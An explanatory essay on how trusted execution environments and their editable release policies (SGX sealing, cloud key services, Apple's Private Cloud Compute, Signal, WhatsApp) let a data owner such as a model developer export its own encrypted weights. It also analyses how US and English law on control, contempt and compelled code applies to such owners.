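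A policy can be only as precise as the measurement it checks. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, that the launch measurement on AMD's SEV-SNP typically covers only the virtual firmware. A policy that checks nothing else will approve any operating system that this firmware will start. One remedy is to put hashes of the operating system's kernel, start-up files and settings into a table inside the firmware, so that the launch measurement covers them too. Intel's TDX has four extra registers that can record what happens after launch. Whoever writes the policy has to know about these options and use them, and a short policy may approve far more software than its writer realises.

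### The roles in the internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines seven roles for the parties in this process in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. One company or device can fill several of these roles.

| Role | Task | In the weights example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The TEE on the operator's machine |
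| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the values to compare with the evidence | The developer for the image, the chip maker for the firmware |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and produces a result | The checking part of the developer's key service |
| Verifier Owner | Sets the policy for judging the evidence | The developer |
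| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The part of the key service that releases the key |
| Relying Party Owner | Sets the policy for acting on the result | The developer |

The Verifier Owner controls *M* and *v*. The IETF describes this party as typically an administrator authorized to configure the "Appraisal Policy for Evidence", the rules that the verifier applies. The IETF's example checks include whether a value is in a set, which covers *m* ∈ *M*, and whether it falls within a range, which covers *f* ≥ *v*.

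In the weights example, the developer builds the program, supplies the hash that identifies it, and writes the policy that approves the hash. The IETF expects companies to combine roles like this, and notes that a Verifier Owner who is also the Reference Value Provider can include the reference values in the policy. For the developer, this may mean that an engineer copies a hash from the build software's output into a settings file.

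The word "owner" can mislead here because the IETF also uses it for the owner of the device that produces the evidence. The IETF says that in many cases this owner must not be able to alter the part of the device that takes measurements or extract its keys. In a rented data centre, the cloud operator owns the device. The hardware is supposed to prevent the operator from accessing the signing key, but the developer is entitled to change the policy.

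The standard lets the relying party require its owner to go through remote attestation before it accepts an updated policy. This could stop an intruder from sending a new policy from a hacked laptop, but it would not stop a change the developer wanted, because the developer's own laptop would pass. The IETF treats policy changes as routine and warns that a policy may change immediately after a machine produces its evidence.

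### Sealing to a program or to its author

Intel's SGX has a small version of the release rule in the processor, without a key service. An SGX enclave loses its contents whenever it stops, even if the computer has only gone to sleep. A program that needs to keep a secret therefore has to save it on an ordinary disk, where anyone in charge of the computer can copy the file. Intel protects the file through sealing, in which the enclave gets a key from the processor, encrypts the secret with it and saves the ciphertext. An enclave that later gets the same key can decrypt the file.

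The processor computes the key from several inputs, which in simplified form are:

> sealing key = *F*(secrets in this processor, chosen identity, debug or production mode)

The same inputs to *F* always give the same key, and a change to any of them gives a different key that won't open the file. The secrets are in the processor's fuses, and Intel (2016) states that it does not know one of them. The programmer chooses between two identities:

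- MRENCLAVE is a hash of the program as the processor loads it. Only an identical program on the same machine can open the file.
- MRSIGNER is a hash of the author's public key. Any program that the same author has signed can open the file on that machine.

Sealing with MRENCLAVE limits *M* in the release rule to a single hash, while sealing with MRSIGNER extends it to every program the author has signed or ever will sign. With MRSIGNER, the author can approve a new program just by signing it, without editing a policy or sending a request that a key service might record.

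Programmers have a good reason to choose MRSIGNER. Fixing a bug changes the program's hash, so the repaired program cannot read a secret sealed with MRENCLAVE unless they also build a way to transfer it from the old version. Intel's simplified sealing function uses MRSIGNER by default, so a programmer who doesn't choose gets the more permissive option.

An enclave in debug mode gets a different key from one in production mode. Intel's *Video Series* explains that this is meant to stop people from using Intel's debugger to expose sealed secrets. The enclave's author can still sign a production enclave that prints the secret, but would need to run it on a machine that holds a sealed copy, because each processor derives its own key.

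### Secret Network's master key

Secret Network met that condition. It is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and it runs programs inside SGX enclaves so that the computers' operators cannot read users' data. The enclaves all share a master secret, the consensus seed. A new computer that shows it has a genuine enclave receives the seed and seals a copy on its disk.

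SCRT Labs, which developed the network's software, chose MRSIGNER sealing in 2020. Its *Request for Feedback* (2023) explains that MRENCLAVE would have required a handover of the seed at every upgrade. Building the handover would have delayed the launch by at least six months, and a mistake in it could have locked everyone out of the network for good.

*Network level*, Secret Network's documentation page on weaknesses in its design, acknowledges that SCRT Labs, as the signer of the code, could work out the seed and the network's private key through actions "not controllable or visible on-chain".

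SCRT Labs could have extracted the seed without any flaw in SGX. It could have written an enclave that prints the seed, signed it, and run it on one of its own computers that had already joined the network. Because the signer and processor were the same as before, the processor would have derived the same sealing key, and the new enclave could have opened the file holding the seed. All this would have happened offline on a single machine and left no trace on the network, so SCRT Labs also had no way to prove that it hadn't done it.

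Secret Network held votes on software upgrades, which could decide which version people ran in public. But its enclaves did not check the results, so a vote could not decide which version could open a sealed file on SCRT Labs' own computer.

SCRT Labs wrote in 2023 that, after a move to MRENCLAVE, it would "no longer be able to decrypt the entire state at will", and added that it had never done so. This is good evidence that the company had the ability, since it had nothing to gain by inventing it, but outsiders have to trust its claim that it never used it.

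Since version 1.18 of Secret Network, released in 2025, an old enclave hands the network's keys to a new one only if the validators, who run the computers that confirm entries in the ledger, have approved the new program's hash. Secret Network also created an emergency procedure in case a faulty new enclave brings the network down. Validators with 66 percent of the voting power, or any 11 of 25 on a fixed list, can instruct the old enclave to export the keys to a repaired version.

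SCRT Labs could at first veto new enclaves. Its *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing* describes a design in which a new enclave needed both the validators' approval and the company's signature. A post by Secret Network (2026) called the signature redundant and unnecessarily centralising, and Secret Network's *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.24.1* lists the signature's removal among the changes.

These changes moved the power to edit *M* from one company to a group of validators, who could still approve a harmful program. During the 2023 discussion, a forum member suggested letting individual applications refuse to move to a new enclave, to protect themselves even from a majority of the validators. SCRT Labs liked the idea but replied that a new enclave could in theory do anything once it had the seed, so the network would need a completely different way of encrypting its data.

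A new sealing method also doesn't invalidate any copies of the seed already made. Secret Network planned to replace the seed as the last stage of the work. It has since announced, in *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum*, that SCRT Labs would end its official support for the network on September 1, 2026.

### Cloud key services and their editable policies

A company that rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft can keep its release policy in the operator's key service, but must then trust the operator with the key. These services' documentation shows who can change *M*.

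AWS sells isolated virtual machines called Nitro Enclaves. AWS's hypervisor produces their attestation documents, so the release rule relies on AWS's signature instead of the chip maker's. Each key in AWS's key service has a key policy that lists who may do what with it. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* gives a sample policy that lets a tenant's data-processing software decrypt with a key only if the enclave's image has a particular hash. The service compares that hash with the one in the attestation document and, if they match, returns a response that only the enclave can decrypt.

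The tenant can change the approved hash in a minute or two. According to AWS's *Change a key policy*, someone with permission opens the key's page, switches to the policy text, edits it and saves. A script can also fetch the policy and send back a new version with the PutKeyPolicy command. Neither method includes a check of the newly approved image. Both work only on keys in the user's own AWS account, so another tenant cannot use them to add a hash.

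Inside the account, AWS separates key administrators, who manage a key but have no permission to encrypt or decrypt with it, from key users, who can encrypt and decrypt but can't change the key's policy. This separation doesn't stop an administrator from doing both. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that administrators can give themselves permissions the policy did not grant them, because they can rewrite it.

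The default key policy can let a tenant's staff bypass the enclave. It gives the account that owns a key full access to it, and lets the account's administrators grant that access to others. This includes permission to decrypt, as AWS notes in its guide to attestation conditions. If a tenant adds a rule about enclaves but leaves the default statement in place, its administrators could still authorise a colleague to decrypt the weights key from an ordinary laptop. The service would return the key unencrypted without requiring an attestation document. AWS recommends narrower permissions and explains how to exclude decryption from the default statement. Following this advice makes the tenant safer from careless or dishonest staff, but an administrator who can still edit the policy can restore the permission.

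AWS also offers an equivalent of MRSIGNER. An enclave's measurements can include a hash of the certificate that the tenant used to sign the image, as well as a hash of the image itself. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* notes that a policy based on the certificate stays valid when the image changes. For the best flexibility, it recommends combining the certificate with a check on the permissions of the machine that launched the enclave. Under such a policy, whoever holds the tenant's signing key can approve a new program without changing the policy.

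Microsoft's Azure cloud has a similar service called Secure Key Release. The SGX samples in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* come close to the release rule above, since they check the author, the exact program and a security version number. The samples for confidential virtual machines are much looser. One releases the key to any machine that has genuine AMD SEV-SNP hardware and that Microsoft's attestation service classes as compliant, without checking a hash of the tenant's own software.

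In Microsoft's full walkthrough, the tenant also gives one particular virtual machine permission to request the key. This limits which machine can receive the key, but not which programs that machine may run. Tenants can write stricter policies. One of the samples, for containers (packages that hold a program and the files it needs), includes a hash of the rules that determine which containers may start. The walkthrough's output shows that the tenant can still change the release policy, although Microsoft lets an owner make a policy permanent.

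Azure assigns the roles in the IETF standard differently from the weights example. Microsoft's attestation service is the verifier, and its key service is the relying party. If the tenant uses the shared attestation service, Microsoft decides what counts as a compliant machine, and the tenant decides what to do with the result.

### The administrator inside a confidential virtual machine

An administrator who can log in to a confidential virtual machine doesn't need to change *M*. Hardware takes the launch measurement when the machine starts, so the measurement stays the same if the administrator logs in an hour later, installs a program and copies the decrypted weights to another disk. Russinovich and colleagues considered this full control "too coarse in many cases".

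Microsoft's Azure walkthrough shows how easily an administrator can add software to a confidential virtual machine after launch. The reader signs in to the running machine, installs some packages, compiles a small attestation program and runs it with administrator rights. The program obtains a signed token from Microsoft's attestation service, and a script then exchanges the token for the key. The launch measurement covers none of the newly installed software. The token remains valid for eight hours, so the software could change a great deal between the attestation and the release of the key. The key service encrypts the key on its way to the virtual machine, but the administrator controls the machine that decrypts it.

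This is convenient for most tenants, because they can move an existing system into a confidential virtual machine without rewriting it, and their staff can repair it in the usual way. A hospital that only wants to keep its cloud operator out of patient records may be happy for its own administrators to have access.

A developer with valuable weights can build a stricter system by making an image that nobody can log in to and using a launch measurement that covers the whole operating system. It can also use confidential containers, which, as Russinovich and colleagues explain, may run inside a virtual machine that keeps its administrator from accessing them. These designs protect the weights from the developer's staff as long as *M* contains only the locked images. But the developer can build a version with a login and add its hash to *M*.

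### An approved program that exports the weights

In the weights example, a developer does this deliberately. A program called Serve answers customers' requests. Its hash begins with a41c, and the release policy has *M* = {a41c} and *v* = 10. The operator's machine runs firmware version 12. The key service releases the weights key only to attested code.

The developer now writes a second program, Export, whose hash begins with 9e07. Export decrypts the weights as Serve does, re-encrypts them with a public key whose private half is on a computer in the developer's office, and writes the result to the operator's disk. If the operator launches Export at this point, the key service will not release the key that decrypts the weights, because Export's hash is not in *M*.

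An engineer at the developer then edits the policy so that *M* = {a41c, 9e07}, and the operator launches Export again. The hardware hashes the program and puts 9e07 in the attestation report, along with firmware version 12 and the public key Export just generated. It signs the report with its genuine key. The key service confirms that the signature is valid, that 9e07 is in *M*, and that 12 is at least 10. It then encrypts the weights key for Export and sends it.

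Export decrypts the weights inside the TEE and writes them to a new encrypted file. The developer downloads this file and decrypts it in the office to get the weights in plain form. The operator carries every message and stores both files but cannot read the weights.

The same checks would still stop an operator that tried something similar. Suppose the operator altered Serve so that it leaked the weights, giving it a hash that begins with 5b2d:

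| Program | Signature valid? | *m* in *M*? | Firmware at least *v*? | Key released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export, before the policy change | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Export, after the policy change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serve, with the operator's alterations | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The hardware works the same way in all four cases, and every report it signs is accurate. Export and the operator's leaky version of Serve both take the weights out of the TEE. The key service treats them differently only because the developer approved one of them.

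The developer could then take 9e07 out of *M* again. Customers would have noticed nothing, because Serve would have been running throughout. The key request might still have been logged. AWS, for example, includes the enclave's measurements in the log entry for each attested key request. An auditor with access to the developer's log could find 9e07, but would need a copy of Export to learn what the program did. Outsiders may not know which hashes are in *M*, because the IETF recommends care about keeping such policies confidential, since they could help an attacker.

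Other arrangements would save the developer some of this work. If the policy accepted anything with the developer's signature, the engineer could sign Export without changing the policy. If an administrator could log in to the virtual machine, they could copy the weights out of Serve without writing a second program. And if the key policy still contained the default AWS statement, the developer's staff could decrypt the key and the weights file on an office computer without using the TEE.

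The power to edit *M* also lets the developer repair its software. If researchers found a serious flaw in Serve, the corrected version would have a new hash, and it could not obtain the weights key until someone approved that hash. The release rule can't allow the repair and forbid Export, because both are new entries in the same set. The developer can require a second employee to review the code behind each new hash, which would stop one dishonest engineer from approving Export alone. It would not stop the company from exporting its own weights, because both employees work for it.

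## Why an order addressed to the data owner can be obeyed

A developer that can take its own weights out of a TEE by approving an exporting program can do the same when a court orders it to. The policy edit, the attestation report and the key service's check would all be identical. The argument has four steps:

1. A TEE withholds data only from parties whose code the release policy does not approve.
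2. The data owner writes the release policy.
3. A valid order obliges its addressee to use the powers it has.
4. So the TEE puts no obstacle between the data owner and compliance.

This conclusion is only about the TEE. The owner may have good reasons to fight an order, which may be too broad, cover privileged material or come from a court without jurisdiction. Those reasons would also apply if the weights were stored unencrypted on a disk in the owner's office.

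### Owners with no readable copy or no exportable key

A TEE often keeps out the data owner too, since the key service would reject a request from an engineer's laptop. Some owners may never have had a readable copy of their data. For example, a developer that trained a model inside a TEE and exported the weights only in encrypted form could truthfully tell a court that nobody at the company had ever seen them unencrypted.

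That would not excuse the developer in a US civil case. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers requests for documents between the parties to a lawsuit, extends to stored data that is usable only "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form". The committee that revised the rule in 1970 noted that when the other side can use the data only through the respondent's devices, a court may require the respondent to use them. The committee had print-outs of computer data in mind, and the rule does not mention encryption, but the developer is in much the same position as a company in 1970 with a reel of tape that only its own machine could read. Courts also expect the result to be usable. When the e-mail service Lavabit answered a 2013 order for its encryption keys with a print-out in tiny type, the judge fined it $5,000 a day until it supplied a proper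 copy.

Some data owners keep their keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys internally and never exports them. A model developer that does this could prove that it can't hand over the key, but it could still obey an order for the model's weights. The module will use the key for any program that satisfies the release policy, so the developer can approve a program that exports the weights and hand over the output.

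The second step, that the owner writes the policy, is not true of every system. Azure lets an owner make a release policy permanent, and an owner can also give someone else the power to change it. The argument does not apply to an owner that has done either and kept no spare key.

### Orders for a company's own records

The law that applies to the encrypted weights file depends on whom the government asks for it, because the file is a customer's data to the cloud operator but one of the developer's own records.

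Schwartz's *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (2018) criticises legal analysts for looking at one US access law at a time, with much of the attention on the Stored Communications Act. That law applies to the cloud operator, but several other instruments reach the developer directly:

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Request for production | The other side in a lawsuit | Relevant records that a party controls |
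| Civil subpoena | Usually a lawyer, in a court's name | The same, from a company outside the lawsuit |
| Grand jury subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, in a court's name | Records that may bear on a crime |
| Administrative summons | An agency such as the Internal Revenue Service | Records that a statute lets the agency examine |
| Stored Communications Act warrant | A judge | Content that a provider holds for its customers |

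The developer has less protection when an order is addressed to it than when one is addressed to the operator. A warrant for the operator's copy requires probable cause, but a grand jury can subpoena the developer without it. In a lawsuit, one side sends a request for production directly to the other, which has 30 days to answer or object. No judge needs to see the request unless the sides disagree.

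Encryption would hinder a physical search of the developer's office more than an order to produce data. Agents with a search warrant may seize what they find without the company's help, but they could end up with a disk they cannot read. An order to produce requires the company to decrypt the data.

A company also lacks the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which a person can invoke when a court orders them to unlock a personal laptop. US courts disagree about when this succeeds. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wilson v. United States* (1911) that a corporation must produce its records even if they incriminate it. An officer who holds those records for the company cannot refuse on the ground that they incriminate him personally.

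### Possession, custody or control

Civil requests and subpoenas reach whatever is in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control". The federal rules have used this phrase since 1938 without defining it. Possession and custody are usually easy to establish, so most disputes are about control. Rodriguez (2026), a federal judge, describes the two main tests in *Who Has "Possession, Custody, or Control" of the Employee's Personal Mobile Device?*:

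- **Legal right:** a party controls data if it has a legal right to obtain it on demand, for instance under a contract.
- **Practical ability:** a party controls data if it can in practice get it from whoever has it, even without a legal right.

The choice of test depends on the court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, uses the legal right test. Courts in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, use the practical ability test. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a 2022 New York ruling, access to an affiliate's document in the normal course of business may count as control under this test. Courts in the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits have used both tests.

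Both tests have critics. The Sedona Conference is an institute where judges and lawyers draft guidance for courts. Its *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2024) calls for abolishing the practical ability test, on the grounds that courts have held parties responsible for documents they could not actually obtain. Rodriguez agrees that this test is too broad but considers the legal right test too narrow, because it encourages evasion.

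These disagreements matter for employees' phones and foreign parent companies, but they make little difference to a data owner, who has control under both tests. The developer has a contractual right to retrieve its encrypted file from the operator, and the practical ability to decrypt it because it can edit the release policy. Even under the narrower test that the Sedona Conference prefers, a company that hands its payroll to a contractor still controls the payroll data if it can demand the data back. A developer that rents a server has kept at least as much control, since the operator cannot read the file.

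The Sedona Conference also proposes that courts presume in a company's favour if it decided on hosting and access in good faith and for business reasons. A developer that adopted a TEE to keep out its cloud operator would fit that description. The presumption might help if the developer's control were in doubt, but not if its staff can still approve a new program in a few minutes.

A company does not always control data that is useful to its business. Rodriguez recounts a 2006 defamation suit in which the plaintiff wanted a *New York Times* reporter's interview notes, which the reporter kept on a flash drive. The newspaper's agreement with the reporters' union let journalists keep unpublished material, and this reporter had not shared the notes with anyone. The court found that the *Times* had "ceded any legal rights" to the notes. The weights example would resemble this case only if somebody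 else owned the weights and could refuse to give them to the developer.

### Encrypted data under English law

Rule 34 drew on English practice, and the English test for control is still close to the American legal right test. Under England's Civil Procedure Rules, a party controls any document that it physically possesses or has a right to possess, inspect or copy.

Britain also has a statute that covers encrypted data, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. If police lawfully obtain the encrypted weights file from a cloud operator and have the necessary permission, they can serve the developer with a notice under section 49 requiring it to make the file intelligible. The developer can normally supply the readable data and keep the key, although a notice can demand the key itself in special circumstances. Knowingly failing to comply is a crime, punishable by up to two years in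 prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

The Act also treats a person as possessing a key if someone under their control has it, or if they have an immediate right of access to it. If prosecutors show that a defendant had a key before the notice arrived, the court presumes that the defendant still has it. If the defendant produces enough evidence to put this in doubt, prosecutors must prove possession beyond a reasonable doubt.

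American courts have to apply general rules about "usable form" and "control" to a release policy. The English statute was written for encryption, so a data owner has less room under it to argue that decrypting data is different from producing it.

### When an owner says it cannot comply

US courts enforce their orders through contempt. Civil contempt means fines or jail until the person complies, while criminal contempt punishes past defiance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* describes good-faith inability to comply as a complete defence to criminal contempt, though the defendant must demonstrate it.

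The main precedent on civil contempt is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Rylander* (1983). The Internal Revenue Service had summoned Rylander to produce the records of two companies he led as president. He avoided service for months, then missed the hearing on whether to enforce the summons. At the contempt hearing he swore that he did not have the records but refused to answer questions about this. The Court ruled against him. Someone who lacks control of the records must say so at the enforcement hearing. By the contempt stage, the only defence left is a present inability to comply, and the person must produce evidence of it. The Fourth Circuit, in *US v. Melina Ali*, reads this as an inability that arose after the enforcement proceeding.

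A developer that blames its TEE for its failure to comply would therefore have to raise that defence early and let the other side cross-examine its engineers. It could easily prove that the TEE blocks unapproved programs. But the engineers would then be asked who can approve a program, and the defence would fail if they truthfully answered that the developer can.

The closest parallel to a release policy comes from *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002), an Eleventh Circuit case about an offshore trust. Lawrence put about $7 million into the trust in January 1991, two months before he lost an arbitration that left him owing $20.4 million. He kept the sole power to appoint the trustees. A later amendment barred the exercise of his powers under duress, and another excluded him from ever benefiting from the trust.

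When a bankruptcy court ordered Lawrence to turn over the money, he named the bankruptcy trustee as the trust's new trustee. He heard nothing back, presumably because of the duress clause, and claimed that he could do no more. The court jailed him and fined him $10,000 a day. The Eleventh Circuit upheld this because Lawrence could still appoint trustees who could make him a beneficiary again and give him everything. Similarly, a developer that cannot read the weights inside a TEE can approve a program that exports them.

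The duress clause resembles a company rule that staff must reject any court-ordered policy change. The judges held the clause void against creditors under Florida trust law, which would not apply to a release policy. But they also thought its only apparent purpose was to help Lawrence evade contempt "while merely feigning compliance", and a judge could easily say the same about the company rule.

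The Eleventh Circuit added that even a real impossibility would not have helped Lawrence, because he had created it himself. He had done so before the bankruptcy case began, but the judges thought this made no difference, since he had expected to lose the arbitration. The Sixth Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. Paul Lay*, where the defendant gave his assets to relatives and then pleaded that he could not afford the work a court had ordered. (The Cologne scholars had a similar worry about cloud operators that lock themselves out.)

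It is not clear how far this rule goes. In *Rylander*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that when compliance is impossible, there is no reason to proceed with civil contempt. Justice Marshall's dissent went further, describing existing law as excusing people from civil contempt when they could no longer comply, even if they had wrongly failed to comply earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the appeals courts' treatment of self-created inability. In Lawrence's case, self-created inability was only a fallback ground, because the judges had already found that he could comply. He spent about seven years in jail, and the judges accepted that he could not be kept there once it had no realistic prospect of changing his mind.

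An owner that has destroyed its only key could use this uncertainty to its advantage. If it destroyed the key after receiving the order, it would also risk prosecution for obstruction. None of these doctrines helps an owner that can still edit its release policy, because that owner can comply.

### Orders that would require new code

The strongest legal objection a developer could raise is that an order for records does not oblige it to write, approve or sign software. The objection is strong because US courts have not settled how far they can compel a company to write new code.

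The objection often does not arise, because developers may keep an unencrypted copy of the weights from training, a backup of the key, or an approved program with an export function. It is relevant only if the developer has none of these and would have to create an exporting program to comply.

A court could treat writing that program as part of the burden of production. An order to produce specifies a result and leaves the method to the company, and companies routinely write scripts to extract records from databases. The committee that revised Rule 34 in 1970 expected the burden to vary by case, and noted that courts could narrow a request or make the requesting side pay. Courts often say that the rule does not require anyone to create a new document, but the weights already exist and the program would only make them readable.

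The developer would reply that a duty to hand over records does not include the separate act of approving code to get around its own security. The government has relied on the All Writs Act to compel acts of this kind. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order requiring a phone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court noted that the company regularly used such devices itself, and warned that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties.

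Apple argued in its 2016 dispute with the FBI that writing and signing software to weaken an iPhone went well beyond this. A data owner would have a weaker case than Apple, because it owns the records and so is not a third party, and a program to export them would not endanger anyone else's device. The authority could also write the program itself and ask the developer only to approve the hash. That would remove most of the burden, but a court would still have to decide whether it can force a company to approve code the company opposes.

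The objection is stronger when an order covers data that nobody has stored. Suppose a program in a TEE erases each customer's prompt after answering it. Rule 34 covers stored information, so it does not apply to prompts that customers have not yet typed. To collect them, the developer would have to change the program its customers use. US wiretap law can require communication providers to give technical assistance, within limits. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit rejected an order requiring a company to help the FBI eavesdrop through a car's emergency-call system, because the eavesdropping disabled the service for the driver.

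The British government has a more explicit power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Ministers can require telecommunications operators to maintain the ability to remove encryption the operators have applied, if an independent judicial commissioner approves. This power covers telecommunications operators, so it would not necessarily apply to a developer's own weights.

### Compliance that leaves a trace

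The developer can comply with the order despite attestation logs, but an entry for the program that exports the data, or a record of who approved that program, can reveal that the developer complied.

A company can usually tell its customers about a subpoena, because both sides in a lawsuit know about a request for production and federal rules do not generally bind grand jury witnesses to secrecy. The logs matter more when the law forbids the company to mention an order, as with some intelligence demands. Even then, only the company's own administrators and auditors can see a private log. If the company publishes its approved hashes, outsiders can at least see when it adds one. US courts have not settled whether they could order a company to leave such an entry out of a public log.

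The developer may also be able to comply without creating an entry, for example by restoring the weights key from an offline backup, which would not involve the attestation system.

### A compelled company and a coerced employee

Companies commonly require several employees to approve a change to a release policy. This works well against a criminal or foreign spy who pressures one of them. Suppose a company has five approvers, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of successfully bribing or threatening each one, independently of the others. The attacker has about a 23 percent chance of success if the policy requires one approval, and about a 0.1 percent chance if it requires three.

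The calculation depends on the approvers giving in independently. When a court orders the company to act, management instructs all five, and together they can meet any threshold the company has set. Requiring several approvals may delay compliance by a few days if someone is on holiday or wants to talk to a lawyer.

An approver who refuses is in a similar position to the company president in *Wilson*. In 1910 a grand jury investigating Christopher Wilson subpoenaed his company, United Wireless Telegraph, for books containing copies of his letters. Wilson had the books and refused to give them up, even after a majority of the directors passed a resolution demanding them. The court jailed him until he delivered the books to the company and stopped obstructing it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this, writing that a command to a corporation is in effect "a command to those who are officially responsible"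 for its affairs.

Companies must also use their influence over more junior staff. Rodriguez describes a 1972 ruling that required Douglas Aircraft to have its employees request copies of their own testimony to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so that the company could give the copies to the plaintiffs. One employee had resisted, but the court reasoned that the company plainly had control over its employees. A developer can comply more easily because approving policy changes is part of the approvers' jobs, and the developer can reassign that work if they refuse.

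If the whole management refused, a court could in some cases appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company or its property. An individual can still hold out against a receiver. *Armstrong v. Guccione* concerned a corporate officer jailed for refusing to hand over company records and assets totalling about $16 million. Someone who alone knows a password could hold out in the same way, so a company that requires three approvals out of five is easier to compel than one that relies on a single stubborn administrator, because the change would still go through if two of the five refused.

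Divided approval may also protect an employee who personally receives a legal order. Under the practical ability test, a court might decide that an engineer who can export the weights without anyone else's approval has control of them, but that would be harder to conclude about an engineer who needs two colleagues to agree. Under English law, if several people at a company have a key, a section 49 notice must normally go to the company or a senior officer. Police may serve it on a junior employee only if they cannot reasonably reach anyone more senior.

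The result can change if one of the required approvals must come from a separate organisation that the company cannot instruct or replace. Schwartz describes one such arrangement, the Data Trust cloud, in which a non-US trustee manages the cloud for an American provider. Encryption and trust law effectively bring the data under the law of the trustee's country. An order to the American company then reaches only the powers the company has kept, and the authority may have to ask the trustee for the rest.

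## Services that use TEEs to lock themselves out of their users' data

Apple, Meta and the AI company Cohere run services whose code they write and can change, yet they say they cannot read what users send. These services seem to be an exception to the argument that whoever controls the code can obey an order for the data, because the secret starts with the user, and the user's own device checks the code before sending anything.

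### How Apple handles a request

Apple runs small AI models on its phones and computers, and sends harder requests to larger models in data centres. Those models have to read the requests, so Apple can't use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

Apple's answer is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which gives a server access to the unencrypted request but is meant to keep Apple's staff out. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes roughly this sequence:

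1. **Publication.** Apple signs each version of the server software and enters its measurement in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without outsiders being able to detect it.
2. **Selection.** The user's device asks for available servers, and a load balancer (the program that spreads work across machines) returns a short list. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without showing whose it is.
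3. **Check.** The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurement with the public log.
4. **Encryption.** The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed the check can decrypt it. The load balancer handles the message but has no key for it.
5. **Processing.** One of these servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

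The server also encrypts its disk with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so anything left on the disk by mistake becomes unreadable.

Apple gives administrators no privileged access to the server, so an engineer dealing with an outage can't log in and look at requests, unlike the administrator of an ordinary confidential virtual machine. Apple left out remote login and debugging tools, and the server can run only code that Apple has signed in advance. Instead of a general-purpose logging system, it has a fixed set of measurements and error reports for staff, which Apple reviews beforehand to make sure they contain no user data.

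Apple fills almost every role in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It designs the chips, certifies the servers, runs the data centres, signs the server software, and writes the software on the user's device that checks all of this. It has since extended PCC to Google's cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors. That should make it harder for any one chip maker to vouch for a fake server, although Apple still has "complete control over PCC software".

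### Why approving new code recovers nothing

In the weights example, the encrypted file and its key remain after each run, so a program approved at any time to export the weights will be able to do so.

PCC has no such file and no such key service. The user's device creates the key for each request and applies the release policy itself. In the release rule, *M* is the set of measurements in Apple's public log. Apple can add to *M* by signing and logging a new version, but this affects only later requests. Last month's requests went to servers running last month's software, which deleted them, so an exporting program that Apple approved today could not recover them.

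This protection depends on Apple deleting users' requests as well as on the device checking the server's code. If Apple kept an encrypted history of each user's requests and held the key in its own key service, it would be in the same position as the developer with its weights, even if every device had checked the code correctly.

The user still owns the data and can also be ordered to produce it. A court may be able to get a person's conversation with an AI model from that person's phone, and a company that uses such a service has to produce any prompts and answers it has kept in its own records.

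### Signal, WhatsApp and Cohere

In 2017, Signal, a messaging app run by an American non-profit, announced a service that uses a TEE to find out which of a user's contacts have Signal. The app encrypts the contacts' phone numbers and sends them to an SGX enclave, which returns the matches. Signal later used enclaves to protect a secret that lets users recover account data with a PIN. The enclave limits the number of guesses because a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values.

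Signal's app contains the hash of the enclave it will accept, and Signal publishes the enclave's source code. To move users to a new enclave, Signal must release a new version of the app. This is stricter than PCC, where Apple can get new server software accepted by adding an entry to the log. But Signal's PIN service has to keep users' secrets for a long time, so it can't rely on deletion and depends much more than PCC on the enclave withstanding attack.

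Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages or suggest wording. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the app checks the server using three things built into the app: AMD's root key, the oldest acceptable firmware versions, and the public key of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps the log of approved software. The app refuses to connect unless Cloudflare has signed a record of the server's measurement. These records expire after weeks for the basic server software and months for the AI models. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), one of two outside reviews, notes that another company, Fastly, relays requests between users and Meta.

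The search feature deliberately sends some information out of the TEE. If a question needs recent news, the model writes up to five search queries of at most 100 characters each and sends them unencrypted to Meta, which forwards them to a search engine. Meta says it doesn't link the queries to the user's identity, and users can turn the feature off. With an order for future data, an authority could obtain these queries without attacking the TEE, though it might not be able to tell whose questions prompted them.

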